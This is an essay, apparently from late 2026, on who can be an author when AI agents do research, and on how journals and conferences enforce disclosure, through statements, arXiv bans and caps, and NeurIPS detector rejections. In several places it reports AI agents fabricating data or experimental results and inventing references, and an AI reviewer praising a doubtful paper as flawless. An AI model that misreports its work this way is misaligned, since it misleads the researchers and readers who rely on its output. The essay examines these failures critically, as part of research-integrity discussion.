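The dispute began in the winter of 2022–23, when some researchers listed ChatGPT as a co-author, according to *The ethics of using artificial intelligence in scientific research*. Most publishers soon banned the practice. They generally follow the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), an advisory body for journals, which says AI tools "cannot take responsibility for the submitted work". COPE also says the tools aren't legal entities, so they can't declare conflicts of interest or manage copyright.

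In *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents*, Resnik, Hosseini and Pennock (2026) reconsider the ban on AI authorship now that agents can do so much of the work. They distinguish causing something from being morally responsible for it. If a three-year-old knocks a plate off a shop shelf, the child caused the damage, but we blame the parent, who had a duty to watch the child and understood that duty. In their view, a research agent is like the child because it can run an experiment but doesn't really understand moral duties and has no motivation of its own to follow them. They add that authors must consent to publication, which also requires a moral agent.

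Resnik and colleagues admit that this account of moral agency is controversial, and they don't rule out that future systems will qualify. But the ban can rest on a simpler point, made by a commenter on the blog Silicon Reckoner. Holding someone accountable is useful only if it makes a difference to them, and it makes no difference to software.

Neither argument shows that an agent contributed too little to deserve credit. In the *Editors’ statement on the responsible use of generative AI technologies*, journal editors concede that their ban on AI authorship may look like "sheer stipulation", because they accept that AI might one day write as well as people but still reserve authorship for members of the moral community.

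### What the scientist owes instead

An agent's user must answer for the work if the agent can't. Resnik and colleagues argue that a scientist who uses a research agent has a duty to oversee it, disclose what it did and remain accountable after publication.

They recommend overseeing the agent like a graduate student who will make mistakes and need criticism. The scientist should stay involved throughout the study, even though this gives up some of the time the agent saves. The rule is sensible but hard to follow fully, because agents' logs are so long that a scientist can review the main decisions and still miss an invented number.

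The disclosure should name the system, its version and its training data, and state whether the system designed or ran the experiments. Resnik and colleagues would put this in the methods section, as researchers do when they use an electron microscope. Few users of a commercial model could describe its training data, because companies rarely publish that information.

Accountability means answering questions, sharing data and code, and correcting or retracting the paper if necessary. If the agent fabricated data, the scientist could face a charge of research misconduct. Resnik and colleagues acknowledge that this sounds harsh, because universities don't usually hold a laboratory head fully responsible for a student's fraud. But an agent can't answer for fraud as a student can. United States rules already allow a finding of misconduct for reckless behaviour, and they argue that using AI to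 do research without reviewing its output would be reckless. They also say that such a case would be unprecedented and that institutions need clearer guidance on how to distinguish recklessness from negligence. A scientist who read the whole paper but not the logs would be a difficult case.

### Papers with no eligible author

Levy (2024) points out in *Responsibility is not required for authorship* that many human authors can't answer for their papers either. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) requires every author to contribute substantially, help write or review the paper, approve the final version and accept accountability for all of it. But a large medical trial may need a medical specialist who doesn't understand the statistics and a statistician who can't judge the clinical work, so sometimes nobody can vouch for the whole paper.

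Levy sees three ways to deal with this. Journals could drop accountability as a condition of authorship, in which case he thinks some AI systems already qualify. They could enforce the current rules, which would remove many people from author lists. Or they could make each author accountable only for their own part, which would change existing practice least and still exclude AI. So Levy's objection undermines the demand that every author answer for everything, but it supports naming agents as authors only if journals give up accountability altogether. Resnik and colleagues think journals shouldn't, because flawed data can harm patients and someone has to correct it.

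The biologist who received a finished paper contributed so little that she may not qualify as an author, and the agent can't be one. Resnik and colleagues would prevent this by requiring people to contribute substantially from the start. If it's too late for that, a person could audit the data, reproduce an experiment or propose another interpretation, though Resnik and colleagues call this "less than ideal". This would give the paper an author who could answer for it, but readers who see only the biologist's name might still assume that she made the discovery.

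### The Leiden Declaration and human credit

Mathematicians have taken the rule further in the Leiden Declaration (2026), which was published in June and grew out of a conference at Leiden University on machines and mathematical research. The International Mathematical Union has endorsed it, and more than 2,600 people have signed. It states that credit and responsibility "continue to belong to humans", and asks mathematicians to disclose the tools they use and to remain responsible for the correctness of their results and the completeness of their citations.

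The declaration reserves credit for humans because AI can obscure "the collective human labor behind a result". Models learn from published mathematics and often fail to cite the work they draw on. This complaint is fair, but it doesn't clearly support listing a human author. If a model builds a proof from ten mathematicians' papers, naming the person who typed the prompt doesn't credit those ten. They need to be cited, which is a separate request in the declaration.

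Michael Harris, a member of the group that wrote the Leiden Declaration, describes decisions about who counts as an author as political in Silicon Reckoner's *mathematics is not rational really*. He reads the declaration's rule that only humans can be authors as one of those decisions, rather than as a logical necessity. Some signatories disagree with the rule. Geordie Williamson, of the University of Sydney, called the declaration important and timely in his comment as a signatory, but thought it already "unrealistic" to allow only human authors.

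### A conference that required AI authors

People who want to name agents as authors argue that the ban makes papers less honest. Agents4Science's *Open Conference of AI Agents for Science 2025* (2025) says existing norms encourage researchers "to hide or minimize AI's contributions". At the one-day online conference in October 2025, every paper had to have an AI system as its first author, though people could be co-authors. The system was supposed to have contributed substantially to the planning, execution and writing.

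Each submission had to include two checklists. One, adapted from the NeurIPS conference, covered methods and ethics. In the other, authors reported how much of the work AI had done at each of four stages: developing the hypothesis, designing and running the experiments, analysing the results, and writing. They chose from four categories, ranging from at least 95% human to at least 95% AI, with the two middle categories divided at 50%.

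*Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the organisers received 315 submissions and rejected 62 as incomplete. Three AI reviewers, based on GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, scored the other 253 from 1 to 6. A human expert then read each of the 79 papers that averaged at least 4, without seeing the AI reviews, and the organisers accepted 48.

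The AI reviewers applied very different standards. GPT-5's scores averaged 2.30 and Gemini's averaged 4.23. On the 79 papers that experts also read, GPT-5 differed from the human score by 0.91 points on average, and Gemini by 2.73. Gemini called one paper "technically flawless", although the human reviewer suspected that its authors had reported only their positive results. Because experts saw only papers that had scored well, we can't tell from the conference how many good papers the AI reviewers rejected.

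The organisers also compared how much of the work authors attributed to AI in submitted and accepted papers:

| Reported AI contribution | Submitted | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| At least 95% at every stage | 23.3% | 14.9% |
| More than half at every stage | 56.7% | 55.3% |

Bianchi and colleagues take this to suggest that better papers tended to involve people more, but the evidence is weak. The percentages imply that the organisers accepted about 7 of 59 almost fully automated papers (12%) and about 41 of the other 194 (21%). A gap that large would arise by chance more than one time in ten, and the second row of the table hardly changes. Authors also estimated the shares themselves, and they had a reason to exaggerate AI's part here, whereas at most venues they have a reason to play it down.

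According to the checklists, people contributed more to hypotheses and experimental design and left more of the analysis and writing to AI, though individual papers varied a lot. Science News' *A conference just tested AI agents’ ability to do science* (2025) quotes Silvia Terragni, an engineer at Upwork, who described her company's problems to ChatGPT and asked for ideas for papers. One idea became one of the conference's three top papers. Min Min Fong, an economist who studied car towing in San Francisco, found that AI sped up calculations but kept giving the wrong date for a change in the city's rules. She said that the core scientific work "still remains human-driven".

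Compulsory AI authorship can also misstate how a result was made. The conference required an AI first author however the work was divided, so readers of the 48 accepted papers could learn the division of labour from the checklist but not from the author line. Only about eight of the papers used a specialised research agent, and most relied on general-purpose commercial models.

People still had to answer for the papers. An automated search flagged at least one reference as possibly invented in about 56% of the complete submissions, though some of the flagged references may be real ones that the search missed. Bianchi and colleagues conclude that human co-authors need to check references carefully. The organisers recommend that journals use a more detailed checklist of human and AI contributions, which any journal could adopt while keeping its ban on AI authors.

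Recent figures also weaken the claim that researchers will be honest about AI use only if the author line changes. The share of mathematics preprints acknowledging AI use rose from 4% in April to 25% in August, when 6% credited AI with a substantial research contribution (Abrishami, 2026, *In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use*). Nobody knows how many other authors used AI without disclosing it, but many were evidently willing to disclose it under the existing norms.

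A better argument for naming agents is consistency. The mathematician Max Lieblich, whose essay Torres (2026) summarises in *No. 031*, worries that treating AI use as something to disclose makes it seem shameful. He would credit AI as we credit people, with co-authorship for substantive work and an acknowledgement for assistance. His argument doesn't settle who answers for the agent's part. Another reader of Silicon Reckoner suggests listing AI as a co-author with no responsibility, since the human authors already have to answer for the whole paper. That would work if readers understood that not every listed author was responsible for the paper.

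### How OpenAI and Anthropic sign

*What does generative AI mean for science?*, by Middleton, Shaw and Gauntlett, describes a February 2026 preprint by four physicists who had used ChatGPT 5.2 extensively. The preprint listed Kevin Weil of OpenAI as a co-author "on behalf of" the model, so a person's name appeared in place of the software's.

In May, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had disproved Erdős's unit-distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The paper's only listed author was "OpenAI". Lance Fortnow, a complexity theorist, discusses the choice in Computational Complexity's *Authorship in the AI Age* (2026). OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck told him that the result was an achievement of the whole company and that he didn't want to single out the people who had prompted the model and checked the proof. Fortnow agreed in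 this case. He compared the paper to the one confirming the Higgs boson, which has "ATLAS Collaboration" on the author line and nearly three thousand names at the end. He thought that if OpenAI published its paper formally, it should likewise list everyone who had worked on the model.

Anthropic then announced its own disproof of the conjecture, and a reader of Fortnow's blog pointed out that "Claude" was now an author. Readers can guess that Anthropic stands behind such a paper, but Claude's name on it doesn't commit any person to answering for it. In November, by contrast, the announcement of a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, about the distribution of prime numbers, came from a person. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted it on his own website as work he had done with Claude, according to Pagel (2026), in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*

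In August, OpenAI explained in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* that its system had generated the arguments, so claiming human authorship would "misrepresent both the system's contribution and the nature of genuine human intellectual work". OpenAI staff had helped prepare the manuscripts and the computer-checked proofs, and the company took responsibility for their correctness without claiming human authorship. In Silicon Reckoner's *Quick clarification on authorship*, Harris quotes a Leiden Declaration author who called the move "very clever and extremely political".

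COPE's argument against AI authors doesn't obviously apply to a company such as OpenAI, which is a legal entity that can own copyright, declare its interests and pay damages. Harris quotes a stricter policy from the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a major publisher of computer science. It requires every author to be "an identifiable human being" and doesn't currently permit collective authorship, so neither "OpenAI" nor "Claude" could sign a paper in an ACM journal.

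A dispute over the August results soon tested what OpenAI's promise covered. In Scientific American's *OpenAI's latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*, Stephen Miller, a mathematician at Yeshiva University, said the company had effectively plagiarised him. OpenAI's result on how densely balls can fill high-dimensional space relied on an argument from a 2016 paper he had co-written, but OpenAI presented the argument as new. The key step in another result combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019. OpenAI had announced that there had been no progress on the problems' main results for at least a decade, and later changed the wording.

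OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the company took responsibility for the results' correctness and planned small updates to the paper. But Miller's complaint was about attribution, and a computer can confirm every step of a proof without detecting that a crucial idea came from someone else. The Leiden Declaration makes human authors responsible for citations as well as correctness. Naming a different author wouldn't have given Miller his citation, but a company that signs its own papers could accept responsibility for both.

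The same is true of the dispute over Navier–Stokes, a famous problem about the motion of fluids. Smithsonian's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize* raises the possibility that OpenAI's models used data from two mathematicians working on a similar breakthrough, which OpenAI has denied. András Juhász, an Oxford mathematician, argues in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026) that people should separate complaints about competition from complaints about attribution and broken confidences. A company may start work on a problem after hearing rumours of a rival's progress without taking anyone's ideas. Finding out whether it took any requires evidence about the model's data and prompts, no matter who signed the paper.

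Fortnow would treat a model differently once it is public. If an outsider used it to solve an open problem, even with a single prompt, he thinks the outsider, not the company, should be the author and should disclose the model's role. This rule is workable for crediting developers, but the same model could produce the same proof from the same prompt before and after its release, so readers couldn't learn from the change of author how the proof was found.

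### What the author line leaves out

Naming the agent more precisely doesn't tell readers how it was used. In *AI-assisted Proofs Come with Additional Responsibilities*, Huiberts gives the example of a statement that a model proved a paper's first three lemmas (intermediate results), which she calls "distributing credit, not a description of methods". She wants to know which models the author tried, how often each found the key idea, what hints it received and where its ideas came from. Two papers could carry the same names and acknowledgement even if the model found one proof on the first attempt and the other on the two-hundredth. That difference matters to anyone deciding whether to use the model on a similar problem.

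In *Evaluating mathematical merit*, Qi Guo (2026), a mathematician at Renmin University of China, also separates credit from method. He would have authors disclose what AI did, such as searching the literature or repairing a proof, but credit them only for what standard AI tools couldn't reproduce, even if they had done the rest by hand. The drawback is that as the tools improve, a proof that earned full credit in January might earn much less by December, unless judges used the tools available when the author did the work.

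Some results also have no one who understands them. *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), written by a group of mathematicians after a survey that drew more than 600 replies, makes recommendations for this case. If a mathematician fully understands a result, that person should submit the paper and give talks about it, as usual. If nobody does, the company that produced it should search for earlier work, write a readable proof and explain how it chose the problem. It should also help pay for mathematicians to study the result, with independent nonprofit organisations deciding how to spend the money. A "clear plurality" of respondents supported these recommendations, which doesn't show that most mathematicians do. But the proposal addresses a lack of understanding that neither a human signature nor a computer-checked proof can fix, since a company can guarantee that a theorem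 is true even when none of its staff can explain why.

To keep track of agents without making them authors, Resnik and colleagues suggest giving each one an identifier, like the serial number on a laboratory instrument. Papers would cite the identifier so that researchers could look for errors associated with a particular agent. Deciding when an updated agent needs a new identifier is difficult. If the identifier stayed the same after a major update, it could link papers from two systems with quite different faults.

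## Disclosure statements, penalties and submission limits

Many conferences and journals now ask authors to disclose their use of AI. Some no longer rely on authors' word alone. arXiv, the main site where physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists post papers before peer review, suspends people for obvious AI errors and limits how often they can submit. One track of the NeurIPS conference used software to detect AI-written text and rejected nearly a fifth of its submissions. Disclosure statements take less work to administer and are easier on honest authors, but they do little to stop people who ignore the rules.

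### The case for statements

A disclosure statement takes an author a few minutes to write and requires almost no work from the conference. Nobody has to set a limit on AI use in advance, because readers can decide for themselves how much is too much. Readers who distrust machine-written proofs can check them closely, and those who only need the data can skip the statement. Resnik and colleagues also assign disclosure as a duty to scientists who use research agents. An author who has taken responsibility in writing will find it harder to blame the software later.

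Kretschmer (2026), in *On AI Disclosures*, argues that journals and conferences in the mathematical sciences should require detailed disclosure statements. His own essay has a good one, which tells readers in two sentences which model he used and which facts they might want to check. He used GPT-5.6 Sol to find examples of computer use in mathematics, search for legal precedents, recall words when he remembered only their meanings, and help with the bibliography. He did all the writing himself.

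A disclosure statement can also protect its author. Software that detects AI-written text makes mistakes, and Mohapatra and Pruthi (2026) point out in *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* that a statement written before any accusation is evidence of how much AI the author used.

### ICLR's list of tasks

Kretschmer served on the programme committee of SODA 2027, a leading algorithms conference that required disclosure. He found its rule so vague as to be useless, and only a few authors wrote enough to help reviewers. ICLR's rule for its 2027 conference is much more specific. ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for research and writing papers* divides common research tasks into those that authors must disclose and those that they should. Grouped by stage of research, the two lists are:

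| Stage | Must disclose | Should disclose |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas | Proposing or refining hypotheses; developing theories or conceptual frameworks | Brainstorming; finding topics or gaps; finding and summarising literature; looking up information |
| Mathematics | Formulating claims; supplying key ingredients of a proof; helping to write proofs | – |
| Data and experiments | Generating synthetic data; designing or commenting on methods and experiments; implementing methods; cleaning data | Writing survey questions; suggesting experimental settings; writing or editing code; creating other artifacts; transcribing recordings |
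| Analysis | Qualitative analysis; interpreting results | Making or changing figures |
| Writing | Translation | Drafting; editing; formatting references; suggesting a structure, title or keywords |

Authors disclose their use of AI in a mandatory section of the paper, which doesn't count towards the page limit, and give some of the same information on the submission form. ICLR provides sample wording. Authors list the "must disclose" tasks for which they used AI, those for which they didn't, and those that don't apply to their paper. They add any tasks from the other list, explain how they checked the AI's work, and take responsibility for the final version. If a model's output introduces a substantial falsehood, plagiarism or misrepresentation, ICLR treats it as a breach of its code of ethics by the authors and may desk-reject the paper (reject it without a full review). The policy doesn't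 specify a penalty for an incomplete statement.

The list covers the parts of a study that matter most, but it fits research agents poorly in places. Authors must disclose that AI implemented their methods but not that it wrote code, though an agent usually does both at once. The item on hypotheses covers both proposing and refining them, so a scientist who asked a chatbot to sharpen her own hypothesis would report the same task as one who let an agent choose one. The sample wording also omits which model the authors used and how many attempts it needed, details that Huiberts wants for proofs. ICLR encourages authors to add as much detail as they like, so a careful author can fill these gaps.

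### Looser rules from a publisher and the European Commission

Oxford University Press revised its guidelines in September 2026. According to *Supporting researchers to disclose AI use with confidence* (Heaton, 2026), the press expects book and journal authors to be open about any "significant" use of AI and to verify its output. A separate policy for journals outlines which uses to disclose. The press had surveyed more than 2,600 researchers and found strong support for disclosure, but 74% were unclear about what they should disclose. One admitted to keeping their AI use undetectable because of this uncertainty.

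The European Commission's *Living guidelines on the responsible use of generative AI in research* (2026) reach far more people but have less force. They address researchers, their institutions and their funders. They are non-binding and give way to any specific legal or institutional rule. They treat disclosure as necessary for trust and leave accountability with researchers and their institutions. The new edition, completed in October, also has guidance on AI agents. The Commission's announcement, *ERA Living Guidelines on the responsible use of Generative AI in research updated* (2026), says that more autonomous tools make oversight and accountability more important.

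The European Commission's previous edition, from May, asked researchers to report "substantial" use and gave examples. Basic editing didn't count, but interpreting data, reviewing literature or developing hypotheses could. ICLR similarly distinguishes polishing a paper from shaping its results. The main difference is that ICLR goes through the tasks one by one, whereas under a general standard authors must decide for themselves what counts as "significant" or "substantial", which many evidently find difficult. However, a general standard won't go out of date as quickly when agents take on new kinds of work.

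Rules are changing quickly. *Updated PLOS Medicine policies on the use of artificial intelligence* (Routledge, 2026) describes another publisher's revision in early December. A team that starts a long study today may have to submit it under rules that don't exist yet, and will struggle to comply if it hasn't kept notes.

### What authors disclose

Mohapatra and Pruthi checked the policies of 65 leading computer-science conferences and found that 35 had rules on disclosure. Most of the 35 took these rules from professional societies. The societies had made only minor changes to them since early 2023, when research agents barely existed, and none specified which details a disclosure statement should contain.

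The two researchers then asked 109 computer scientists how necessary disclosure is for each of 21 tasks, on a scale from 1 (unnecessary) to 5 (always necessary). They compared the answers with 13,867 real statements, which a language model had extracted and sorted. These came from 64% of the papers submitted to ICLR 2026 and 40% of those accepted at EMNLP 2025, a conference on language processing. The table shows how often the statements mentioned four of the tasks:

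| Task | Necessity rating | ICLR 2026 statements | EMNLP 2025 statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generating synthetic data | 4.02 | 2.1% | 2.5% |
| Translating a paper | 3.31 | 1.6% | 2.0% |
| Writing or editing code | 2.96 | 16.1% | 23.3% |
| Editing for readability | below 2.5 | 96.5% | 81.4% |

Authors mostly disclose the uses of AI that their colleagues care least about. Far more people use AI to edit prose than to generate data, so this pattern doesn't prove that authors are hiding anything. Measuring concealment would require knowing how they actually used AI.

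In most of the statements, authors also didn't accept responsibility for AI-assisted work. Among the people surveyed, 71% expected them to, but 77% of the ICLR statements and 98% of the EMNLP statements didn't include such a declaration. Counting papers with no statement, only about 15% of ICLR submissions and fewer than 1% of EMNLP papers included one. Conference rules hold authors responsible whether or not they declare it, but if one purpose of a statement is to make them acknowledge this, most statements don't achieve it.

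The same disclosure statement appeared word for word in 95 ICLR submissions that had no authors in common. It was thorough, explaining that AI had only polished the language and that the authors took full responsibility. A detector classified the text as AI-generated. The statement may have been accurate in all 95 cases, but readers can't tell from the wording. ICLR's new sample wording closely follows a template that Mohapatra and Pruthi proposed. It will probably make statements more complete and may also make more of them look alike.

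The survey also found that the degree of human involvement matters a lot to readers. When the AI did most of the work under loose supervision, the average rating rose by 0.49 points, and when a person did most of it, the rating fell by 0.44. This 0.93-point difference is larger than the gap between writing code and proposing hypotheses (3.54). A list of tasks doesn't show the degree of human involvement unless authors explain how closely they supervised each one. The respondents came through professional networks and mailing lists, so people with strong views on disclosure may be overrepresented.

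Disclosure was far rarer in journals, at least until early 2025. In *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*, He and Bu (2025) collected the policies of 5,114 leading journals and estimated how much AI-generated text appeared in 5.2 million papers. About 70% of the journals had a policy, and nearly all of these allowed AI but required disclosure. The amount of AI text grew at about the same rate in journals with and without a policy. Of the 75,172 papers published since 2023 whose full text He and Bu could search, only 76, about 0.1%, disclosed using AI for writing. The rate had risen to only 0.43% by early 2025, and they estimated that about 40 papers from that time showed signs of AI use for each one that disclosed it.

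The finding on growth is weak evidence of whether the policies worked, since most of them asked authors to declare AI use, not to reduce it. Two thirds of the papers that declared AI use came from journals with a policy, close to those journals' share of the sample, so having a policy made no obvious difference to disclosure either. The count of 76 is probably too low, because He and Bu looked for statements in the methods and acknowledgements, while many journals want them in a section just before the references. They also didn't know when each journal had adopted its policy, so some of the papers may predate the policies.

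### What honesty costs authors

In the Oxford University Press survey, 44% of researchers feared that disclosing AI use would harm how others saw their work. A 2026 experiment by Akpinar and colleagues, summarised by Mohapatra and Pruthi, gives some support to this fear. People rated research abstracts that disclosed different amounts of human and AI involvement. Abstracts disclosed as fully AI-written scored lowest for quality and trust, although some of them may have been worse abstracts. Human-written abstracts edited by AI scored highest for clarity. When there was no disclosure statement, people speculated about who had written the text, and adding one settled their suspicions and made them more trusting.

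Disclosure therefore seems to help authors who used AI lightly and expose those who relied on it for everything, rather than lowering trust for everyone. That is a problem for research agents, because a scientist who handed over a whole study has the most to disclose and the strongest reason to hide it.

An author who discloses machine translation may reveal that English isn't their first language, which could prejudice a reviewer. Mohapatra and Pruthi suggest hiding such disclosures until the review is over, but ICLR's rule puts them in the paper itself.

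### Cheap papers and costly checking

Disclosure statements work only if authors want readers to know what they did. SODA 2027 received about 50% more submissions than expected. Of the 42 papers assigned to Kretschmer, at least 12 were poor and relied heavily on AI. He could dismiss half of those at a glance. The rest took longer, and one got good scores from experts who had read its polished opening pages but not the empty proofs further on. Another submission's authors admitted they had never read it. They were testing whether a machine-written paper could get past human reviewers, and they planned to train their system on the feedback. People who broke SODA's disclosure rule rarely faced discipline.

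The case for penalties and limits rests on this imbalance of effort. If an author spends ten minutes instructing an agent and three reviewers then spend four hours each on the paper, the reviewers do 72 times as much work as the author. A truthful disclosure statement would save them work only if they could reject the paper because of it. Zerbato (2026), in *Verona Declaration on the Use of Generative AI in Computing Research*, describes the same problem for science as a whole. AI could produce almost unlimited material, but people can accept only as much as they can scrutinise.

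### arXiv's one-year ban

In May 2026 arXiv announced a one-year ban for authors who submit unchecked AI output. Research-integrity experts quoted in Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) supported the ban but doubted that arXiv could enforce it at scale.

CERN Courier (2026) reports that arXiv requires "incontrovertible evidence of hallucinatory AI generation" to penalize an author. References to papers that don't exist would qualify, as would a leftover note from the model to fill in the real experimental numbers. An algorithm looks for suspect papers, and readers can report ones it misses. After the year, authors can ask for reinstatement, but arXiv may accept only peer-reviewed work from them at first, typically for three submissions.

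This standard should protect honest authors who check the references and read the paper before submitting it. But the ban would have missed the agent in MLR-Bench that made up experimental results if its references were real, because an invented accuracy figure looks just like a measured one. Since the ban mainly punishes carelessness, it will catch fewer papers if newer models make fewer obvious slips, even if their results are no more reliable. Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, says that detection tools have a short useful life because AI keeps improving and users adapt to arXiv's measures.

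arXiv normally holds everyone who agreed to be listed as an author jointly responsible for a paper, so a statistician who checked her own section could be suspended over a reference that a colleague never looked up. If a paper in the name of a collaboration of thousands of physicists broke the rule, arXiv would instead leave the collaboration to find and punish whoever had posted it. There are good reasons not to suspend thousands of people over one mistake, but the same reasons apply to a team of five in which one person handled the references.

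### Limits on how much people can submit

A limit on submissions doesn't require anyone to prove how a paper was written. Since 1 October 2026, each person can submit at most two new papers a month to arXiv and can have only three active at once. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) explains that the time it took to write a paper used to limit submissions, and volunteer moderators only had to restrain a few unusually prolific people. arXiv received 20,569 submissions in September 2024. In September 2026 it received 40,363, which generated almost 9,000 support tickets. Boboris calls the cap a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation tools and works out what to expect of authors who use AI.

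The cap hasn't reduced the total so far. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports a record 42,152 submissions in October, 4.4% more than in September. Over the previous two years, submissions had grown by an average of about 2.8% a month. One month is too little to judge by, since the October figure might have been higher without the cap. But a personal limit can't do much if the growth comes from many people who each submit one or two papers. The cap is also easy to get around. telescoper (2026), an astrophysics blogger, notes that it applies only to the person who submits a paper, so members of a large group can take turns.

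Avasthi (2026) objects to the principle of a cap. She argues that AI tools and automated laboratories now let a researcher get from a question to an answer in days, and that the cap ties the pace of science to how much time volunteer moderators have. Rejected papers also count towards the limit, so a moderator's mistake can use up half of an author's monthly allowance. She is right that a cap restricts productive laboratories as well as paper mills. But researchers with three small results can often combine them into one fuller paper, which would also save moderators and readers time. The cap does more harm when results are unrelated or another group might publish first.

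For 2027, ICLR limits each author to 20 submissions. Newcomers may submit only one paper that has no author qualified to review for the conference. ICLR bases the second limit on figures from 2026, when about 20% of submissions had no qualified reviewer among their authors. It desk-rejected a quarter of these and accepted the ones that went to full review at about half the rate of papers by authors on its programme committee.

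The newcomer limit may remove fewer papers than it seems. About 40% of the papers without a qualified reviewer had authors who submitted more than one such paper. At the 2026 rates, the limit would therefore affect at most 8% of all submissions, and it would remove fewer because each author could still submit one. ICLR expects higher rates in 2027, so the limit may matter more then. The 20-paper limit affects even fewer people, since under 0.2% of authors submitted more than 20 papers in 2026, and none of them had more than 20 accepted.

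ICLR acknowledges that some of the papers without a qualified reviewer were excellent, and that the limit could hold back experienced researchers from other fields and junior researchers who have several good papers to resubmit after poor reviews. The limit also gives newcomers a reason to add a qualified reviewer who did no work on the paper, which could lead to more false author lists. ICLR is watching for this, and will continue to publish the names of all authors after review, including those of rejected papers, which may deter people who care about their reputation.

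### Detecting AI text at NeurIPS

The NeurIPS track for position papers, which argue for a view instead of reporting experiments, tried the most direct enforcement. Its 2026 policy let authors use AI in their research but required them to write the paper substantially themselves, using AI only for small changes such as copy-editing. NeurIPS (2026) described the enforcement in a blog post of 2 June, *AI-Generated Papers in the NeurIPS 2026 Position Paper Track*.

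The track's chairs used Pangram, a commercial detector that splits a paper into passages and estimates the probability that each contains AI-generated text. A paper's score is the percentage of its passages that count as AI-generated, meaning that this probability exceeds 75%. With the usual passages of 250 to 350 words, 273 of 969 submissions scored 100%. A single AI-written paragraph can cause a whole passage of that length to count as AI-generated, so the chairs switched to passages of about 100 words. This reduced the share of papers scoring at least 90% from 42.7% to 12.7%.

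They then combined the score with other evidence:

| Detector score | Other evidence | Outcome | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% or more | None needed | Desk rejection | 77 |
| 80% or more | An author had another desk-rejected paper, or had submitted several papers alone | Desk rejection | 79 |
| 50% or more | The authors denied using AI or made no declaration | Desk rejection | 22 |
| 80% to under 90% | None | Request for evidence | 123 |

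In total, NeurIPS rejected 178 papers, normally with no right of appeal, and gave authors until 15 June to show that they had followed the policy on another 123. About 300 more papers scored at least 50% but faced no action, so the thresholds were fairly lenient.

The 22 rejections in the third row suggest a practical use for disclosure statements. A score of 60% would lead to rejection for an author who had denied using AI, but not for one who had admitted it. This rewards honesty, which ordinary disclosure rules rarely do. It also makes lying risky, but only for people whose writing a detector can recognise.

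### False positives and the burden of proof

Nobody knows how many of the 178 rejections were mistaken. The chairs cite audits in which Pangram wrongly flagged fewer than one human-written text in 1,000. They also ran it on 159 papers from a 2022 conference, before the release of ChatGPT, and none scored even 50%. That result rules out an error rate above about 2% for papers with no AI editing. But the NeurIPS policy allowed some AI editing, and the test doesn't measure what matters most to honest authors, which is how often the detector flags papers that they wrote and AI only copy-edited.

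To test this, the chairs had GPT-5.5 edit ten passages of about 100 words each, and Pangram flagged none of the permitted edits. The sample is small, and a detector that wrongly flagged a quarter of such passages would still have about a 6% chance of flagging none of the ten. Evidence from ICLR 2026 is more reassuring. Roughly 62% of its submissions disclosed AI editing, according to figures from Mohapatra and Pruthi, but NeurIPS reports that Pangram classified only 1% of ICLR's accepted papers as AI-generated. If accepted papers used AI for editing about as often as other submissions, ordinary AI editing seldom triggers the detector.

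A detector with a low error rate can still harm some authors. If 600 of the 969 papers had followed the policy and the detector wrongly flagged 1% of them, about six honest teams would have faced a desk rejection or a request for evidence. These errors might not be random. He and Bu caution that detection methods can mistake formulaic technical prose, or the style of people writing in a second language, for AI text. An author whose natural style resembles a model's could also get high scores on paper after paper.

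The second row of the table adds to this risk. Authors could normally defend a paper that scored 85%, but not if any one of them had another paper rejected. A student could therefore lose a paper because of something a co-author submitted with other people. Past violations are relevant evidence, but they are a better reason to examine a paper more closely than to refuse its authors a hearing.

Detection also measures the wrong thing for most agent-produced research. A scientist who wrote up an agent's invented results in her own words could score close to zero, while one who ran a careful experiment and had a model draft the report could score close to 100%. The NeurIPS rule makes some sense for position papers, where the written argument is most of the contribution, but a conference that applied it to experimental papers would learn little about whether the experiments were sound.

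The chairs put the burden of proof on authors because they think the research community shouldn't have to do the work of telling responsible AI use from irresponsible use. To appeal, authors had to share a version history of the paper and identify a draft from before they used AI, one from just after its heaviest edits, and the final version. They also had to show that the AI had added no new substance and that people had checked the result. NeurIPS would consider equivalent evidence, but an author who had saved over each draft in a single file might have had none. In the Oxford University Press survey, only 36% of researchers kept records of their AI use. Until more of them do, rules like this will penalise some authors who kept poor records as well as those who broke the policy.

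The chairs expect this kind of audit trail to become standard. Trattner (2026), in *AI-assisted research needs a decision record, not just a disclosure*, wants researchers to keep a short record during the study, because a statement that they used AI doesn't show which of their choices the AI influenced.

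## Records that let others check an agent's work

Even when an author honestly discloses that an agent ran the experiments, readers don't know how many it ran or whether the numbers in the paper came from them. To check, they need a provenance record with the logs and code behind the result.

Authors can also make mistakes in their own statements about AI use. *AI Disclosure with DAISY* (Ahmetoglu, Constantinides and Cox, 2026) cites an experiment in which people did creative writing and came up with ideas, sometimes with AI. A week later, they often misremembered which ideas and sentences were their own, especially when they had mixed their work with the AI's. The paper also presents a form that asks authors about each use of AI, and the 31 authors who tried it wrote more complete statements. A log saved during the study can capture details that authors have forgotten or never knew, and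 so couldn't report on a form.

Few papers include records that let others check an agent's work. *AI Disclosure Without Accountability* (2026) examines 80 recent articles from journals with AI disclosure policies. Fourteen disclosed AI use, and only one of those documented it well enough for a reader to reconstruct even part of what the AI had done. The sample is small and wasn't random, so the result is only a rough indication.

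### What an auditor finds in the logs

The best evidence for records comes from Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, who measured how much logs and code help an auditor. They collected studies by two open-source systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist-v2. For each of four flaws, they assembled 200 examples, half of which had the flaw. A language model then looked for it, either in the paper alone or in the paper, logs and code together:

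| Flaw | Accuracy with paper alone | Accuracy with logs and code |
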